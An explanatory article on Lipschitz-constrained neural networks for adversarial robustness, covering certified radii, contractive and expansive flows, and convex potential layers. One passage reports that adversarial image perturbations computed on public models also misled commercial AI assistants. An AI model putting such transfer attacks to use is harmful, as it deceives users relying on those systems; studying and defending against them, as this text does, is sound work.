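# Lipschitz-constrained neural networks built from contractive and expansive flows, and their use for adversarial robustness

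## Small input changes, Lipschitz constants and the certificates they give

A Lipschitz-constrained neural network has a built-in limit on how far its output can move relative to its input. This limit is usually one, so two inputs 0.3 apart have outputs at most 0.3 apart. Engineers want this property mainly for image classifiers, because ordinary classifiers can change their answer when an image is altered too slightly for a person to notice. One way to build in the limit is to treat each layer of the network as a short step along a differential equation. Most steps shrink distances, or at least don't increase them, and the designer allows steps that stretch distances only as far as shrinking steps compensate for them.

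A classifier here is a function s that takes an image, written as a list x of pixel values, and returns a score for each class. It predicts the class with the highest score. The function is a chain of layers, each applied to the output of the one before. Training adjusts the numbers inside the layers, called weights, until the predictions fit a set of labelled images. Ordinary training does not limit how steeply the scores change between those images.

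### Attacks and proofs

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, showed how sharply a network's output can change when its input changes slightly. They took an image that a network classified correctly, picked a wrong label, and searched for the smallest perturbation that would make the network output that label while keeping every pixel in its valid range. The exact problem is too hard to solve, so they used an approximate search. For every network they studied and every image they tried, they found an altered image that looked almost the same as the original but received the wrong label. They named such images adversarial examples.

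These perturbations reduce accuracy far more than random noise does. When Szegedy and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to images of handwritten digits, the digits became hardly readable, but a network still classified 51% of them correctly. Perturbations about a sixteenth as large, chosen by the search, reduced its accuracy to zero. A network can therefore pass any amount of testing with random disturbances and still fail against an adversary. Many of the perturbations also worked on other networks, including some trained on different images.

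The problem persists in models newer than the networks of 2013. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) used a standard attack to compute perturbations on publicly available image models, and found that these perturbations also misled commercial assistants such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6.

A defence can be tested by attacking the network and measuring the share of images it still classifies correctly, called the accuracy under attack. This share is an upper estimate of the true robustness, because a better attack may succeed where the first one failed. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, recount how training on attacked images (adversarial training) held off single-step attacks until attackers moved to several steps, and how a defence called defensive distillation then countered those attacks until attackers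 broke it too.

The alternative is a proof that no perturbation up to a stated size changes the prediction. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) calls robustness "empirical" when it is based on the outcomes of attacks, and "certified" when each input has a guarantee that covers every perturbation in a region around it. The certified radius of an input is the largest perturbation size the proof covers. Certified accuracy at a given size is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least that size.

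Certified accuracy, by contrast, can underestimate robustness, since a network may be stable at an image without anyone being able to prove it. The true robust accuracy therefore lies between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack. If a proof covers 60% of the test images at some perturbation size, and the best known attack of that size leaves 75% correct, the true figure is somewhere between 60% and 75%, but we can't tell where from these measurements. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) stress in their tutorial *Lipschitz Thinking* that being robust and being certifiable are logically independent. A network may be hard to fool even when there is no way to prove it. A linear classifier is trivial to certify, because a formula gives the exact distance from any input to its decision boundary, but if that distance is tiny, the certificate covers only tiny perturbations.

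### The Lipschitz constant of a chain of layers

The Lipschitz constant of a function f is the smallest number L such that

‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L·‖x − y‖ for all inputs x and y.

The bars stand for Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. A function with L at most one is called 1-Lipschitz, or non-expansive.

A linear layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix W and adds a fixed vector b. The vector b cancels when one output is subtracted from another, so the layer's Lipschitz constant L is the largest factor by which W lengthens any vector. This factor is the spectral norm ‖W‖, equal to the largest singular value of W. Activation functions sit between the linear layers and act on each entry separately. The most common one, ReLU, replaces negative entries with zero and has constant 1. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) gives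 1/4 for the S-shaped sigmoid function, correcting a figure of 1 in earlier literature.

Chaining layers multiplies their constants. If f has constant L₁ and g has constant L₂, then applying g to the outputs of f gives

‖g(f(x)) − g(f(y))‖ ≤ L₂·‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L₂·L₁·‖x − y‖,

and the same argument extends to any number of layers. Szegedy and colleagues computed the factors for AlexNet, an image network of 2012 with eight weight layers. The smallest was 2.75 and the largest 11. None of these looks alarming, but their product is about 790,000, and that leaves out AlexNet's normalisation layers.

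The product of the layers' Lipschitz constants is only an upper bound on the network's constant, and it can be far too large. It is exact only if each layer's most stretched output points in the direction that the next layer stretches most. Suppose one layer multiplies the first coordinate by 3 and the second by 0.5, and the next multiplies the first by 0.5 and the second by 3. The product bound is 9, but the two layers together multiply everything by 1.5. *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama, 2018) reports a bound about 40 times the estimated true constant for a small image classifier with ordinary training. The estimate came from the steepest slope found, so the real gap may have been somewhat smaller. Computing the exact constant of a large network takes too much computation to be practical. But if every layer has a constant of at most one, the product bound is also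 at most one, whatever the depth. Most work on Lipschitz-constrained networks starts from this fact.

### From a margin to a certified radius

A bound on L gives a certificate when combined with the margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest score among the other classes. In deployment, the correct class is unknown, so the margin is computed with the predicted class instead. The scores are the raw outputs of the last layer, before any conversion into probabilities.

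Let the score function s have Lipschitz constant L, let y be the top class at the input x, and let j be any other class. Add a perturbation δ to the image. The whole list of scores then moves by at most L·‖δ‖. Write a for the change in the score of class y and b for the change in the score of class j. These are two entries of the list of changes, so

a² + b² ≤ L²·‖δ‖².

The gap between the two scores changes by a − b. Since (a − b)² + (a + b)² = 2(a² + b²), the square of that change is at most 2(a² + b²), and therefore

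|a − b| ≤ √2·L·‖δ‖.

In other words, the difference of two scores is itself a function with a Lipschitz constant of at most √2·L. Before the perturbation the gap was at least the margin M. It stays positive as long as √2·L·‖δ‖ is smaller than M, and this holds for every rival class j at once. No perturbation shorter than

M / (√2·L)

can change the prediction. Tsuzuku and colleagues proved this result in 2018, and it is the standard certificate for Lipschitz-constrained classifiers. Once a bound on L is available, it costs a single run of the network and one division.

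Take a network with L = 1 whose two highest scores are 0.90 and 0.40. The margin is 0.50, so the certified radius is 0.50/1.414, or about 0.354. The worst perturbation of that length would lower the first score by 0.25 and raise the second by 0.25, making both 0.65. A common test size for small colour images is 36/255, about 0.141, on a scale where each pixel value runs from 0 to 1. A 1-Lipschitz network needs a margin of about 0.20 to certify a prediction at that size. This is a small perturbation, since spreading it evenly over the 3,072 values of a 32-by-32 colour image changes each value by less than one of the 255 steps between black and full brightness.

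Some texts use a smaller radius, M/(2L). For example, Ehrhardt, Murari and Sherry (2025), in *Stable neural networks and connections to continuous dynamical systems*, reason that each score can move by at most L·‖δ‖, so the gap between two scores can shrink by at most twice that. This radius is valid but smaller than necessary, because when the whole list of scores moves by at most L·‖δ‖, two scores cannot both move that far. In the example, it is 0.25 instead of 0.354. If size is measured by the largest change to any single entry, the scores can all move by the full amount, and the factor 2 is needed. *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022) shows in an appendix that the general form of the certificate is tight if the Lipschitz constant is all that is known about the network. A larger radius requires more information, such as the weights of the last layer or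 the slope of the scores near the particular image.

The certified radius depends on the margin and the Lipschitz constant L only through their ratio. Multiplying all the weights and biases of the last layer by ten also multiplies every score, the margin and L by ten, but leaves the predictions and certified radii unchanged. Large margins alone are therefore no evidence of robustness, and neither is a small Lipschitz constant, since anyone can shrink the constant by scaling down the scores. Szegedy and colleagues wrote that small bounds on the constant guarantee the absence of adversarial examples, but this holds only where the margins are not correspondingly small.

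Brau and colleagues compare two networks on one photograph. An ordinary residual network with 56 layers had a margin of 10.2, but changing the input by a distance of about 0.07 was enough to reduce it to zero. By the inequality above, this network's Lipschitz constant must be at least about 100. A 1-Lipschitz network had a certified radius of about 0.24 on the same image, which corresponds to a margin of only about 0.34.

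Since L = 1 fixes the scale, the margin in a 1-Lipschitz network is informative, and training can aim to enlarge it with a suitable loss function. The gain can be large even without strict limits on the layers. When Tsuzuku and colleagues trained their small network with the certificate built into the loss, the median certified radius rose from 0.012 to 1.02. The median perturbation enough to fool the ordinarily trained version was 0.97. The bound also became tighter, with the computed constant falling from about 40 times the estimated true constant to 1.42 times.

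A certificate establishes that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. A function that gives every image the same scores, with "cat" highest, has certificates of unlimited radius but is useless. A network can also misclassify a photograph with high confidence and have a certificate that it makes the same mistake on every image within some radius. Certified accuracy accounts for this on a test set by using the labels to count every wrong prediction as a failure, whatever its radius. A deployed system has no labels to check against. Cullen and colleagues conclude that present guarantees may offer "more security theater than actual security". An adversarial example can itself receive a certificate, so one cannot tell from the existence of a certificate whether someone has tampered with the input.

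That seems too harsh a judgment of the mathematics, but it is a fair warning about how people may read it. Because distance is symmetric, if an image arrives with a certified radius of 0.3, then either an attacker moved it by at least 0.3 or the untouched original would have received the same label. This limits what a small perturbation can achieve. The certificate doesn't cover attackers who make larger changes, and it gives no useful guarantee against a slight rotation, which people barely notice but which can change many pixels by a lot.

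### Residual layers as Euler steps

Many deep networks, including the 56-layer one above, consist largely of residual layers. A residual layer adds a learned correction g(x) to its input x, so it outputs x + g(x). Designers introduced this form to make very deep networks trainable. The training signal travels backwards through the network, and each layer multiplies it by some factor, so it can fade to nothing in a long chain of plain layers. In a residual layer, the unchanged x gives the signal a direct path around g.

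The same form appears in a much older subject. A vector field F assigns a velocity to each point of space. Starting at x and following the velocities for a set time leads to some end point, and the map from starting points to end points is the flow of F. Exact formulas for flows are rare, so numerical analysts approximate them. The simplest approximation, the explicit Euler step, holds the velocity fixed for a short time h and moves in a straight line, from x to

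x + h·F(x).

This is a residual layer with the correction g = h·F. Ehrhardt and colleagues note that the designers of residual networks did not have this connection in mind, but it turns a question about deep networks into the long-studied question of whether two points that start close together and follow the same velocities stay close. Meunier, Delattre and colleagues (2021) start from that question in *A Dynamical System Perspective for Lipschitz Neural Networks* to design layers with a guaranteed Lipschitz constant.

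For an ordinary residual layer the guarantee is poor. Suppose that the correction g has Lipschitz constant ε. By the triangle inequality,

‖x + g(x) − y − g(y)‖ ≤ ‖x − y‖ + ‖g(x) − g(y)‖ ≤ (1 + ε)·‖x − y‖,

and a chain of K such layers has a constant of at most (1 + ε)^K. With ε = 0.1 and K = 50 this is 1.1^50, or about 117. The margin of 0.50 that gave a radius of 0.354 now gives one of 0.003, and certifying a perturbation of 36/255 takes a margin of about 23. Dividing all the scores by 117 would make the network 1-Lipschitz on paper, but the margins would shrink by the same factor and the radii would stay where they were.

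Shorter steps do not help either if the network still has to cover the same total time. Five hundred layers with ε = 0.01 give 1.01^500, about 145, which is slightly worse. A smaller total correction does help, and *LipsFormer* (2023), a paper on stable training of image models, recommends scaling corrections down for this reason. But to keep the guaranteed constant of 50 layers below 2, each correction may have a constant of at most about 0.014, which severely limits what each layer can do.

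The bound is this large because it covers the worst case among all corrections with a given Lipschitz constant. *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (2024) also derives a lower bound: when ε is below one, each layer multiplies the distance between two inputs by at least 1 − ε. Fifty layers with ε = 0.1 may therefore multiply a distance by anything from about 0.005 to about 117. Both ends of the range occur, because the corrections in the layers x + 0.1x and x − 0.1x have the same Lipschitz constant, but the first layer stretches every distance by a tenth and the second shrinks it by a tenth.

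The second of these layers is a counterexample to the claim in *LipsFormer* that every residual layer with a non-trivial correction is strictly expansive. *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* (2025) states more carefully that the bound 1 + ε is hard to improve on for a generic correction, but that the whole layer can be 1-Lipschitz for corrections of a special form. The form has to control whether the correction pushes two points apart or pulls them together, which the size of the correction alone does not determine.

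## When a flow shrinks, keeps or stretches distances

Suppose two points start at x(0) and z(0), follow the same vector field F, and reach x(t) and z(t) at time t. The flow is non-expansive if the distance ‖x(t) − z(t)‖ never increases, whatever the starting points. It is contractive if every distance shrinks at least at a fixed exponential rate, and expansive if every distance grows. These definitions apply to the exact flow, and an Euler step has the same property only if the step is short enough.

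### The rate at which two points separate

The squared distance is easier to differentiate than the distance itself. The separation x − z changes with velocity F(x) − F(z), so the product rule gives

d/dt ‖x − z‖² = 2⟨F(x) − F(z), x − z⟩.

The angle brackets stand for the inner product, which multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds the results. The inner product is positive if the velocity difference points along the separation, negative if it points the opposite way, and zero if it is at right angles, in which case the separation turns without changing length. *Designing Stable Neural Networks using Convex Analysis and ODEs* (Sherry, Celledoni and colleagues, 2023) shows that a flow is non-expansive exactly when this inner product is zero or negative for every pair of points. If it were positive for even one pair, trajectories starting at those two points would immediately move apart.

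The one-sided Lipschitz constant turns the sign into a rate. It is the smallest number ν such that

⟨F(x) − F(y), x − y⟩ ≤ ν·‖x − y‖² for all x and y.

The squared distance then grows at a rate of at most 2ν times itself. Ehrhardt and colleagues finish the argument by multiplying the squared distance by e^(−2νt). The derivative of this product is never positive, so the product never rises above its starting value, and taking square roots gives

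‖x(t) − z(t)‖ ≤ e^(νt)·‖x(0) − z(0)‖.

The flow is non-expansive if ν is at most zero and contractive if ν is negative.

Unlike the Lipschitz constant L of the field, ν distinguishes stretching from shrinking. It is 1 for the field x and −1 for −x, although both have L = 1. Since an inner product is never larger than the product of the two lengths, ν is at most L. If we know only L, the best guarantee is that distances grow by a factor of at most e^(Lt). With L = 1 and t = 5, this is about 148, which the earlier factors of 117 for fifty residual layers and 145 for five hundred approach as layers are added. ν can be 0 even when L is infinite. For example, the field −x³ on the real line gets steeper without limit, so it has no finite Lipschitz constant, but it never pushes two points apart.

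Without a constraint, ν can be large enough to make the bound nearly useless. *Approximation properties of neural ODEs* (2025) studies neural ordinary differential equations (neural ODEs), which are networks in which the data follow a learned vector field for a set time. For one model, it reports a one-sided constant of about 4.65, so the flow may stretch distances by a factor of up to 104.6 in one unit of time.

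### The symmetric part of the Jacobian

Nobody can check the inequality for every pair of points one by one. For a differentiable field it is enough to look at one matrix per point, the Jacobian J, which holds the partial derivatives of F. Multiplying J by a small displacement gives the resulting change in velocity. Adding up these changes along the straight line from z to x gives

F(x) − F(z) = ∫₀¹ J(z + s(x − z))·(x − z) ds.

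With v = x − z, the inner product above is therefore the average of ⟨v, Jv⟩ along that line. Every square matrix is the sum of a symmetric part S = (J + Jᵀ)/2 and a skew-symmetric part A = (J − Jᵀ)/2, where ᵀ swaps rows and columns. Since Aᵀ = −A, ⟨v, Av⟩ equals its own negative, so it is zero and only S affects the distance.

Meunier and colleagues derive a two-sided bound from this. Suppose that at time s all eigenvalues of S, at every point of space, lie between κ(s) and λ(s). Then

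e^(∫κ ds)·‖x(0) − z(0)‖ ≤ ‖x(t) − z(t)‖ ≤ e^(∫λ ds)·‖x(0) − z(0)‖,

with both integrals running from 0 to t. For a field that does not change with time, the best λ is the one-sided constant ν. The integral adds up the rates, so a period of shrinking can pay for a period of stretching, and networks that combine the two kinds of flow depend on this. The lower bound matters too. As long as κ is finite, two different inputs never merge in finite time, although the difference between them may become very small.

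The test with S is specific to Euclidean distance. If distance is instead the largest difference in any single entry, the rate is the largest row total of J, where each total adds the diagonal entry, with its sign, to the absolute values of the other entries in that row. *Incremental stability in p=1 and p=∞* (2026) points out that this quantity differs from the usual matrix norm only in keeping the signs of the diagonal entries. The two tests can disagree. For the matrix with rows (−10, 9) and (0, −1), both row totals are −1, so every distance measured by the largest entry shrinks. But the matrix's symmetric part has an eigenvalue of about 0.86, so some Euclidean distances grow at first.

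### Gradient fields and rotations

Choosing a field and then computing S everywhere is hard, so designers prefer fields whose S has a known sign by construction. The main example is the negative gradient of a convex potential V, a scalar function whose graph never curves downwards. Convexity is equivalent to

⟨∇V(x) − ∇V(y), x − y⟩ ≥ 0 for all x and y,

so the field −∇V satisfies the condition for a non-expansive flow directly. In terms of matrices, its Jacobian is minus the matrix of second derivatives of V, which is already symmetric and has no positive eigenvalues.

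Convexity alone does not make a flow contractive. Take V = x₁²/2 in the plane. The flow pulls every point towards the vertical axis, but two points that differ only in x₂ stay the same distance apart. Adding x₂²/4 gives V a curvature of at least 0.5 in every direction. A potential whose curvature is at least μ > 0 in every direction at every point is called μ-strongly convex. The inner product above is then at least μ‖x − y‖², so distances shrink at least as fast as e^(−μt). With μ = 0.5, every distance falls to at most 61% of its initial value after one unit of time.

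Celledoni, Murari and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamical Systems' Based Neural Networks*, use strongly convex potentials to guarantee a rate of contraction, which they need to make up for other layers that may stretch distances. However, their definition of "contractive" requires only that every distance gets strictly smaller. The field −x³ meets this definition but has no guaranteed rate of contraction. After one unit of time, points that started at 0 and 0.1 are still 0.099 apart, and points that started closer to zero have lost an even smaller fraction of their distance. The Lipschitz constant of this flow is therefore 1, which leaves no room for other layers to stretch distances.

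Following the negative gradient of a μ-strongly convex potential shrinks distances, while following the positive gradient stretches them by a factor of at least e^(μt) after time t. If the gradient is also L-Lipschitz, the stretch is at most e^(Lt), so the designer knows how much shrinking is needed to compensate.

Fields that keep every distance are much rarer. A linear field Ax with a skew-symmetric matrix A has S = 0, and its flow is a rotation, possibly in many planes at once. Meunier and colleagues show that any field that keeps all distances must have the form Ax + b, where b is a constant velocity. Swapping i and j in the second derivative ∂ᵢ∂ⱼFₖ changes nothing, because the order of differentiation does not matter, while swapping j and k flips the sign, because the Jacobian is skew-symmetric. Alternating the two swaps leads back to the original expression after three sign flips, so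 each second derivative equals its own negative and must be zero.

A nonlinear flow must therefore shrink or stretch some distances. Meunier and colleagues combine the two building blocks in the field −∇V(x) + Ax. The symmetric part of its Jacobian comes only from V, so the flow is non-expansive for any convex V and any skew-symmetric A. This form does not cover every non-expansive field. For instance, adding a weak enough nonlinear rotational term to −x gives a field whose flow still shrinks all distances. Their paper leaves finding other convenient forms as an open problem.

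### Why negative eigenvalues are not enough

An older criterion uses the eigenvalues of J itself. *Stable Architectures for Deep Neural Networks* (Haber and Ruthotto, 2017) treats a network as stable if no eigenvalue of J has a positive real part and the weights change slowly enough from layer to layer. A follow-up, *Reversible Architectures for Arbitrarily Deep Residual Neural Networks* (2017), also works with the eigenvalues and lists adversarial attacks among the disturbances an unstable network may amplify. One might conclude that eigenvalues with negative real parts protect a network against such attacks.

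Eigenvalues with negative real parts do not guarantee that a flow shrinks distances in the time a network runs for. For example, the linear field whose Jacobian has rows (−1, 10) and (0, −1) has both eigenvalues equal to −1, so every trajectory eventually converges to the origin. But the symmetric part of the Jacobian has rows (−1, 5) and (5, −1), with eigenvalues 4 and −6, so a separation in the direction (1, 1) starts out growing at rate 4. The exact flow multiplies separations by e^(−t) times the matrix with rows (1, 10t) and (0, 1). Its largest stretching factor is about 3.7 at t = 1 and does not fall below 1 until t ≈ 3.6. A network that stops at t = 1 therefore has a Lipschitz constant of about 3.7.

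In the same example, ν = 4, so the symmetric-part bound at t = 1 is e⁴, or about 55, which is fifteen times the true value. The bound is exact for the initial rate, but it assumes that the separation keeps pointing in the most stretched direction, and here the flow turns it away.

Measuring distance differently can recover the missing stability. *Contraction Theory for Nonlinear Stability Analysis and Learning-based Control* (Tsukamoto, Chung and Slotine, 2021) describes how control engineers search for a metric, a rule for weighting directions, in which a given system contracts. If the second coordinate counts ten times as much as the first, the field above contracts at rate 0.5. But converting back to Euclidean distance introduces a factor of up to ten, so the guarantee becomes 10·e^(−0.5t), about 6.1 at t = 1. That constant hardly matters to an engineer who waits for a system to settle,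 but it divides the certified radius of a classifier.

*Robust Convolution Neural ODEs via Contractivity-promoting regularization* (Zakwan, Xu and Ferrari Trecate, 2025) defines contractivity with a leading constant of 1. Its matrix test needs a small correction, because requiring every eigenvalue of J + Jᵀ to be below −ρ guarantees a rate of ρ/2, not ρ. For example, the field −x on the real line has J + Jᵀ = −2, but distances shrink as e^(−t), a rate of 1 rather than 2.

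The eigenvalue criterion is even less reliable when weights differ between layers. Suppose the field alternates between the matrix above and its transpose, using each for one unit of time. The eigenvalues are −1 throughout, yet the largest distance grows by a factor of about 13.8 in every cycle. Haber and Ruthotto exclude such cases by requiring the weights to change slowly, which they encourage in training by penalising weight differences between neighbouring layers. Meunier and colleagues object that "slowly" is too vague to check. The symmetric-part bound needs no such condition, because it integrates the rate at each moment.

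Activation functions can also stop a flow from preserving distances. Haber and Ruthotto propose layers based on σ(Ax + b) with a skew-symmetric A, and illustrate them with a rotation matrix that, in their account, preserves the distances between features. This is roughly right for the small features in their example, where the activation function tanh is close to linear. In general, the Jacobian is DA, where the diagonal matrix D holds the slopes of σ. The eigenvalues of DA still have zero real part, but DA is not skew-symmetric if the slopes differ, and the flow can then stretch distances.

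De Marinis, Guglielmi and colleagues account for this in *Improving the robustness of neural ODEs with minimal weight perturbation* (2025) by taking the largest eigenvalue of the symmetric part of DA over all slopes that the activation function allows. If the slopes range from 0.1 to 1 and A is the matrix with rows (0, −1) and (1, 0), the result is 0.45 instead of zero. This is a safe value for ν in a field of the form σ(Ax + b). The Jacobian of a gradient field is symmetric, so its eigenvalues are the same as those of S and the complication does not arise.

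### Convergence to an equilibrium

Lyapunov stability concerns an equilibrium, a point where the velocity is zero. The equilibrium is stable if trajectories that start close enough to it stay close, and asymptotically stable if they also converge to it. The usual proof of stability uses a Lyapunov function, which is zero at the equilibrium, positive elsewhere, and never increases along a trajectory. Contraction instead concerns the distance between any two trajectories. According to *A differential Lyapunov framework for contraction analysis* (2012), such pairwise notions reduce to Lyapunov's when one of the two trajectories is an equilibrium.

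Exponential convergence of all pairs of trajectories implies exponential convergence to a single trajectory, but the reverse does not hold, as Pham (2007) notes in *A Contraction Theory Approach to Stochastic Incremental Stability*. If two trajectories are each within distance r of an equilibrium, the triangle inequality guarantees only that they are at most 2r apart, which may be much more than their starting distance.

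Suppose every point in the plane circles the origin at an angular speed of ten times its distance from the origin, while drifting inwards at 1% of that distance per unit of time. The squared distance to the origin falls steadily, so it is a Lyapunov function, and all trajectories converge to the origin. If two points start on the same ray, at distances 1 and 1.1, the outer one gains about one radian on the inner one per unit of time. After 3.1 units they are on opposite sides of the origin and about 2.0 apart, twenty times their initial distance. Zakwan and colleagues give this kind of temporary separation as their reason for preferring contraction to asymptotic stability in robust networks.

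Contraction can erase the differences between inputs that a classifier needs. Ehrhardt and colleagues prove that a contractive field that does not change with time has exactly one equilibrium, to which everything converges. Over one unit of time, the flow shrinks all distances by a fixed factor, so by Banach's fixed-point theorem exactly one point ends where it started. That point must stay still throughout, because if it moved in a loop, every other point on the loop would also return after one unit of time. A classifier that ran such a flow forever would give every image the same scores. Real networks stop after a finite time, but Haber and Ruthotto warn that deep networks can still lose the differences between inputs, and with them the training signal. De Marinis and colleagues therefore aim for a moderately positive ν, giving up the guarantee of non-expansiveness to keep more accuracy.

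Some defences instead give the flow several stable equilibria, so that a slightly perturbed image still ends up at the same one as the original. De Marinis and colleagues describe one such method, SODEF, which also pushes the equilibria apart. This can work well deep inside the region that leads to one equilibrium. But two images on opposite sides of a border between regions can start arbitrarily close together and end up near different equilibria. If the flow runs long enough, it stretches the distance between them by an arbitrarily large factor, so no such flow is non-expansive over the whole space. Any certificate for it has to come from analysing the region around the particular image.

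## From a convex potential to a 1-Lipschitz residual layer

The flow down a convex potential never increases distances, but a residual layer takes an Euler step, which can stretch distances that the flow shrinks. For example, the flow of the field −x on the real line multiplies every distance by e^(−h) over a time h. The Euler step moves x to x − hx = (1 − h)x, so it multiplies distances by |1 − h|. For h = 0.5, the two factors are reasonably close, at 0.61 and 0.5. For h = 3, the flow shrinks distances to 5% of their original size, while the Euler step doubles them because it moves each point x to −2x, past zero.

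The factor |1 − h| is at most one exactly when h lies between 0 and 2. For the steeper field −Lx, the upper limit on h is 2/L. If a field's slope is unbounded, no positive step size keeps the Euler step 1-Lipschitz everywhere. For example, the Euler step for the field −x³ is x − hx³, whose slope, 1 − 3hx², drops below −1 once x² exceeds 2/(3h). Even with h = 0.01, the step moves nearby points apart where |x| is greater than about 8.2. A layer therefore needs an L-smooth potential, meaning one whose gradient has a finite Lipschitz constant L, and L must be known.

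### The potential and its gradient

Meunier and colleagues build the potential from functions of one variable. Choose vectors w₁, …, w_k, numbers b₁, …, b_k and a convex function φ, and set

V(x) = φ(w₁·x + b₁) + … + φ(w_k·x + b_k).

A convex function of a linear expression is convex, and so is a sum of convex functions, so V is convex whatever the weights are. Let W be the matrix with rows w₁, …, w_k, and let σ be the derivative of φ, applied to each entry separately. The chain rule gives

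∇V(x) = Wᵀσ(Wx + b).

This gradient is itself a small neural network. W turns the input into k hidden values, or units, σ acts on each of them, and Wᵀ carries the result back to the original space. An Euler step of size h down the potential is the residual layer

x − h·Wᵀσ(Wx + b).

In practice the designer picks the activation function σ, which determines φ. σ has to be non-decreasing, so that φ is convex, and 1-Lipschitz, which limits how fast the gradient of V can change. Computing that gradient means multiplying by W, applying σ and multiplying by Wᵀ. These steps have Lipschitz constants of at most ‖W‖, 1 and ‖W‖, so V is L-smooth with L = ‖W‖². ReLU meets both conditions, with φ(s) = s²/2 for positive s and zero otherwise, and so does tanh, with φ(s) = log cosh s. GELU, a smooth alternative to ReLU common in language models, meets neither, because it decreases for inputs below about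 −0.75 and its slope reaches about 1.13. Of the activation functions that Meunier and colleagues tried in this layer, ReLU worked best.

### Why the two weight matrices must match

An ordinary residual layer x + Bσ(Ax + b) has two independent matrices, whereas here the second is minus the transpose of the first, up to the step size. This restriction is hard to avoid. Consider a ReLU layer with one hidden unit, x + u·σ(a·x + c), where a and u are vectors and c is a number. Where the unit is active, shifting the input by a small v shifts the output by v + (a·v)u, whose squared length is

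‖v‖² + 2(a·v)(u·v) + (a·v)²‖u‖².

The last term is never negative. If some v has a positive inner product with both a and u, the middle term is positive, and the layer stretches v. Such a v exists for any two non-zero vectors unless they point in exactly opposite directions. A 1-Lipschitz layer of this kind must therefore have u = −s·a for some s ≥ 0.

The same argument applies to each unit of a wider layer if some input activates only that unit. Such inputs always exist when the rows of A are linearly independent. The only remaining freedom is one positive factor s per unit. With ReLU, this factor adds nothing new, because multiplying the unit's incoming weights, outgoing weights and bias by √s has the same effect.

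Tying the matrices roughly halves the number of weights. In an image-classification experiment by Sherry and colleagues, the tied network had 254,810 trainable parameters and an untied residual network of the same layout had 497,290. The computation per layer stays about the same, because the layer still multiplies by both W and Wᵀ.

### The step-size limit

For two inputs x and y, let g = ∇V(x) − ∇V(y) be the difference of the gradients. After an Euler step of size h, the squared distance is

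‖x − y − hg‖² = ‖x − y‖² − 2h⟨g, x − y⟩ + h²‖g‖².

The middle term shortens the distance and the last term lengthens it. Convexity guarantees only that the inner product is nonnegative. That is enough for the flow, where h is infinitesimal and the last term disappears. For a finite step, the inner product has to be large whenever g is large.

The Baillon–Haddad theorem supplies this. A convex function V is L-smooth if and only if

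⟨g, x − y⟩ ≥ (1/L)·‖g‖² for all x and y,

a property known as co-coercivity. To derive it from smoothness, fix y and consider the function G(z) = V(z) − ⟨∇V(y), z⟩. It is convex and its gradient vanishes at y, so G is lowest there. Its gradient at x is g. Because G is also L-smooth, moving from x by −g/L lowers G by at least ‖g‖²/(2L). It cannot fall below G(y), so G(x) − G(y) is at least ‖g‖²/(2L). Swapping x and y gives a second inequality, and the sum of the two is the co-coercivity condition.

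Inserting this into the formula for the squared distance gives

‖x − y − hg‖² ≤ ‖x − y‖² − h(2/L − h)·‖g‖².

The subtracted term is never negative as long as h lies between 0 and 2/L. With L = ‖W‖², the layer x − h·Wᵀσ(Wx + b) is 1-Lipschitz for

0 ≤ h ≤ 2/‖W‖².

The limit on h cannot be raised, even for one hidden unit on the real line. With W = 1, b = 0 and ReLU, the layer leaves negative inputs unchanged and multiplies positive ones by 1 − h, so it increases the distance between positive inputs when h exceeds 2.

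For particular weights the limit can still be stricter than necessary. If W has rows 1 and −1 and there are no biases, then ‖W‖² = 2 and the formula allows steps up to 1. But the two units are never active together, so the gradient is x and steps up to 2 are safe. With a bias of 1 on each unit, both are active between −1 and 1, where the gradient is 2x, and steps above 1 are no longer safe. The limit depends only on W, so it has to cover every choice of biases.

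### The convex potential layer

Meunier and colleagues use the largest step that the proof allows. Their convex potential layer (CPL) is

x − (2/‖W‖²)·Wᵀσ(Wx + b).

At this step size the layer is still non-expansive, like the flow, but it no longer approximates the flow. In the one-unit example it becomes −|x|, which folds the line at zero and sends both 3 and −3 to −3. The flow over the same time would shrink positive numbers to 13.5% of their size and would never merge two points. In more dimensions, a CPL with one unit reflects the half-space where the unit is active onto the other half-space. Meunier and colleagues point out that, without a bias, this is the Householder activation function, which appeared in earlier 1-Lipschitz networks.

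With several units, the layer also shrinks some directions. Where all units are active and σ has slope 1, the layer multiplies a direction that W stretches by a factor s by 1 − 2s²/‖W‖². If the singular values of W are 2, √2 and 1, the factors are −1, 0 and 0.5, so the layer flips the first direction without changing its length, erases the second and halves the third. Overestimating ‖W‖ keeps the layer 1-Lipschitz but shortens the step. A computed norm that is 41% too high halves the step, and the layer then erases the first direction instead of flipping it.

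Computing ‖W‖ exactly in every training step would be slow, so the published algorithm estimates it by power iteration, which multiplies a vector repeatedly by W and Wᵀ until it lines up with the most stretched direction. Each layer stores a vector u from the previous training step and proceeds as follows:

1. Compute v = Wu/‖Wu‖, then replace u by Wᵀv/‖Wᵀv‖.
2. Take the inner product of v and Wu as the estimate of ‖W‖, and set h to 2 divided by its square.
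3. Output x − h·Wᵀσ(Wx + b), and keep u for next time.

One round of the first step is enough during training, because the weights change slowly and u is already close to the right direction. Gradient computations treat u and v as constants, which saves time and memory. Before certifying anything, Meunier and colleagues run 100 rounds per layer, since an estimate that is too low makes the step too long. They need to do this only once because the weights no longer change.

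Sherry and colleagues keep the total time of each block fixed instead. When the weights grow so large that a single Euler step would exceed the step-size limit, they divide the time into the smallest number of equal steps that satisfies it. A total time of 2 with ‖W‖² = 5 requires five steps of 0.4, all with the same W and b. The network therefore gets deeper during training without gaining parameters. The size of the weights also matters, because larger weights move the data further along the flow, but in a CPL with ReLU, multiplying W and b by the same positive number leaves the layer unchanged.

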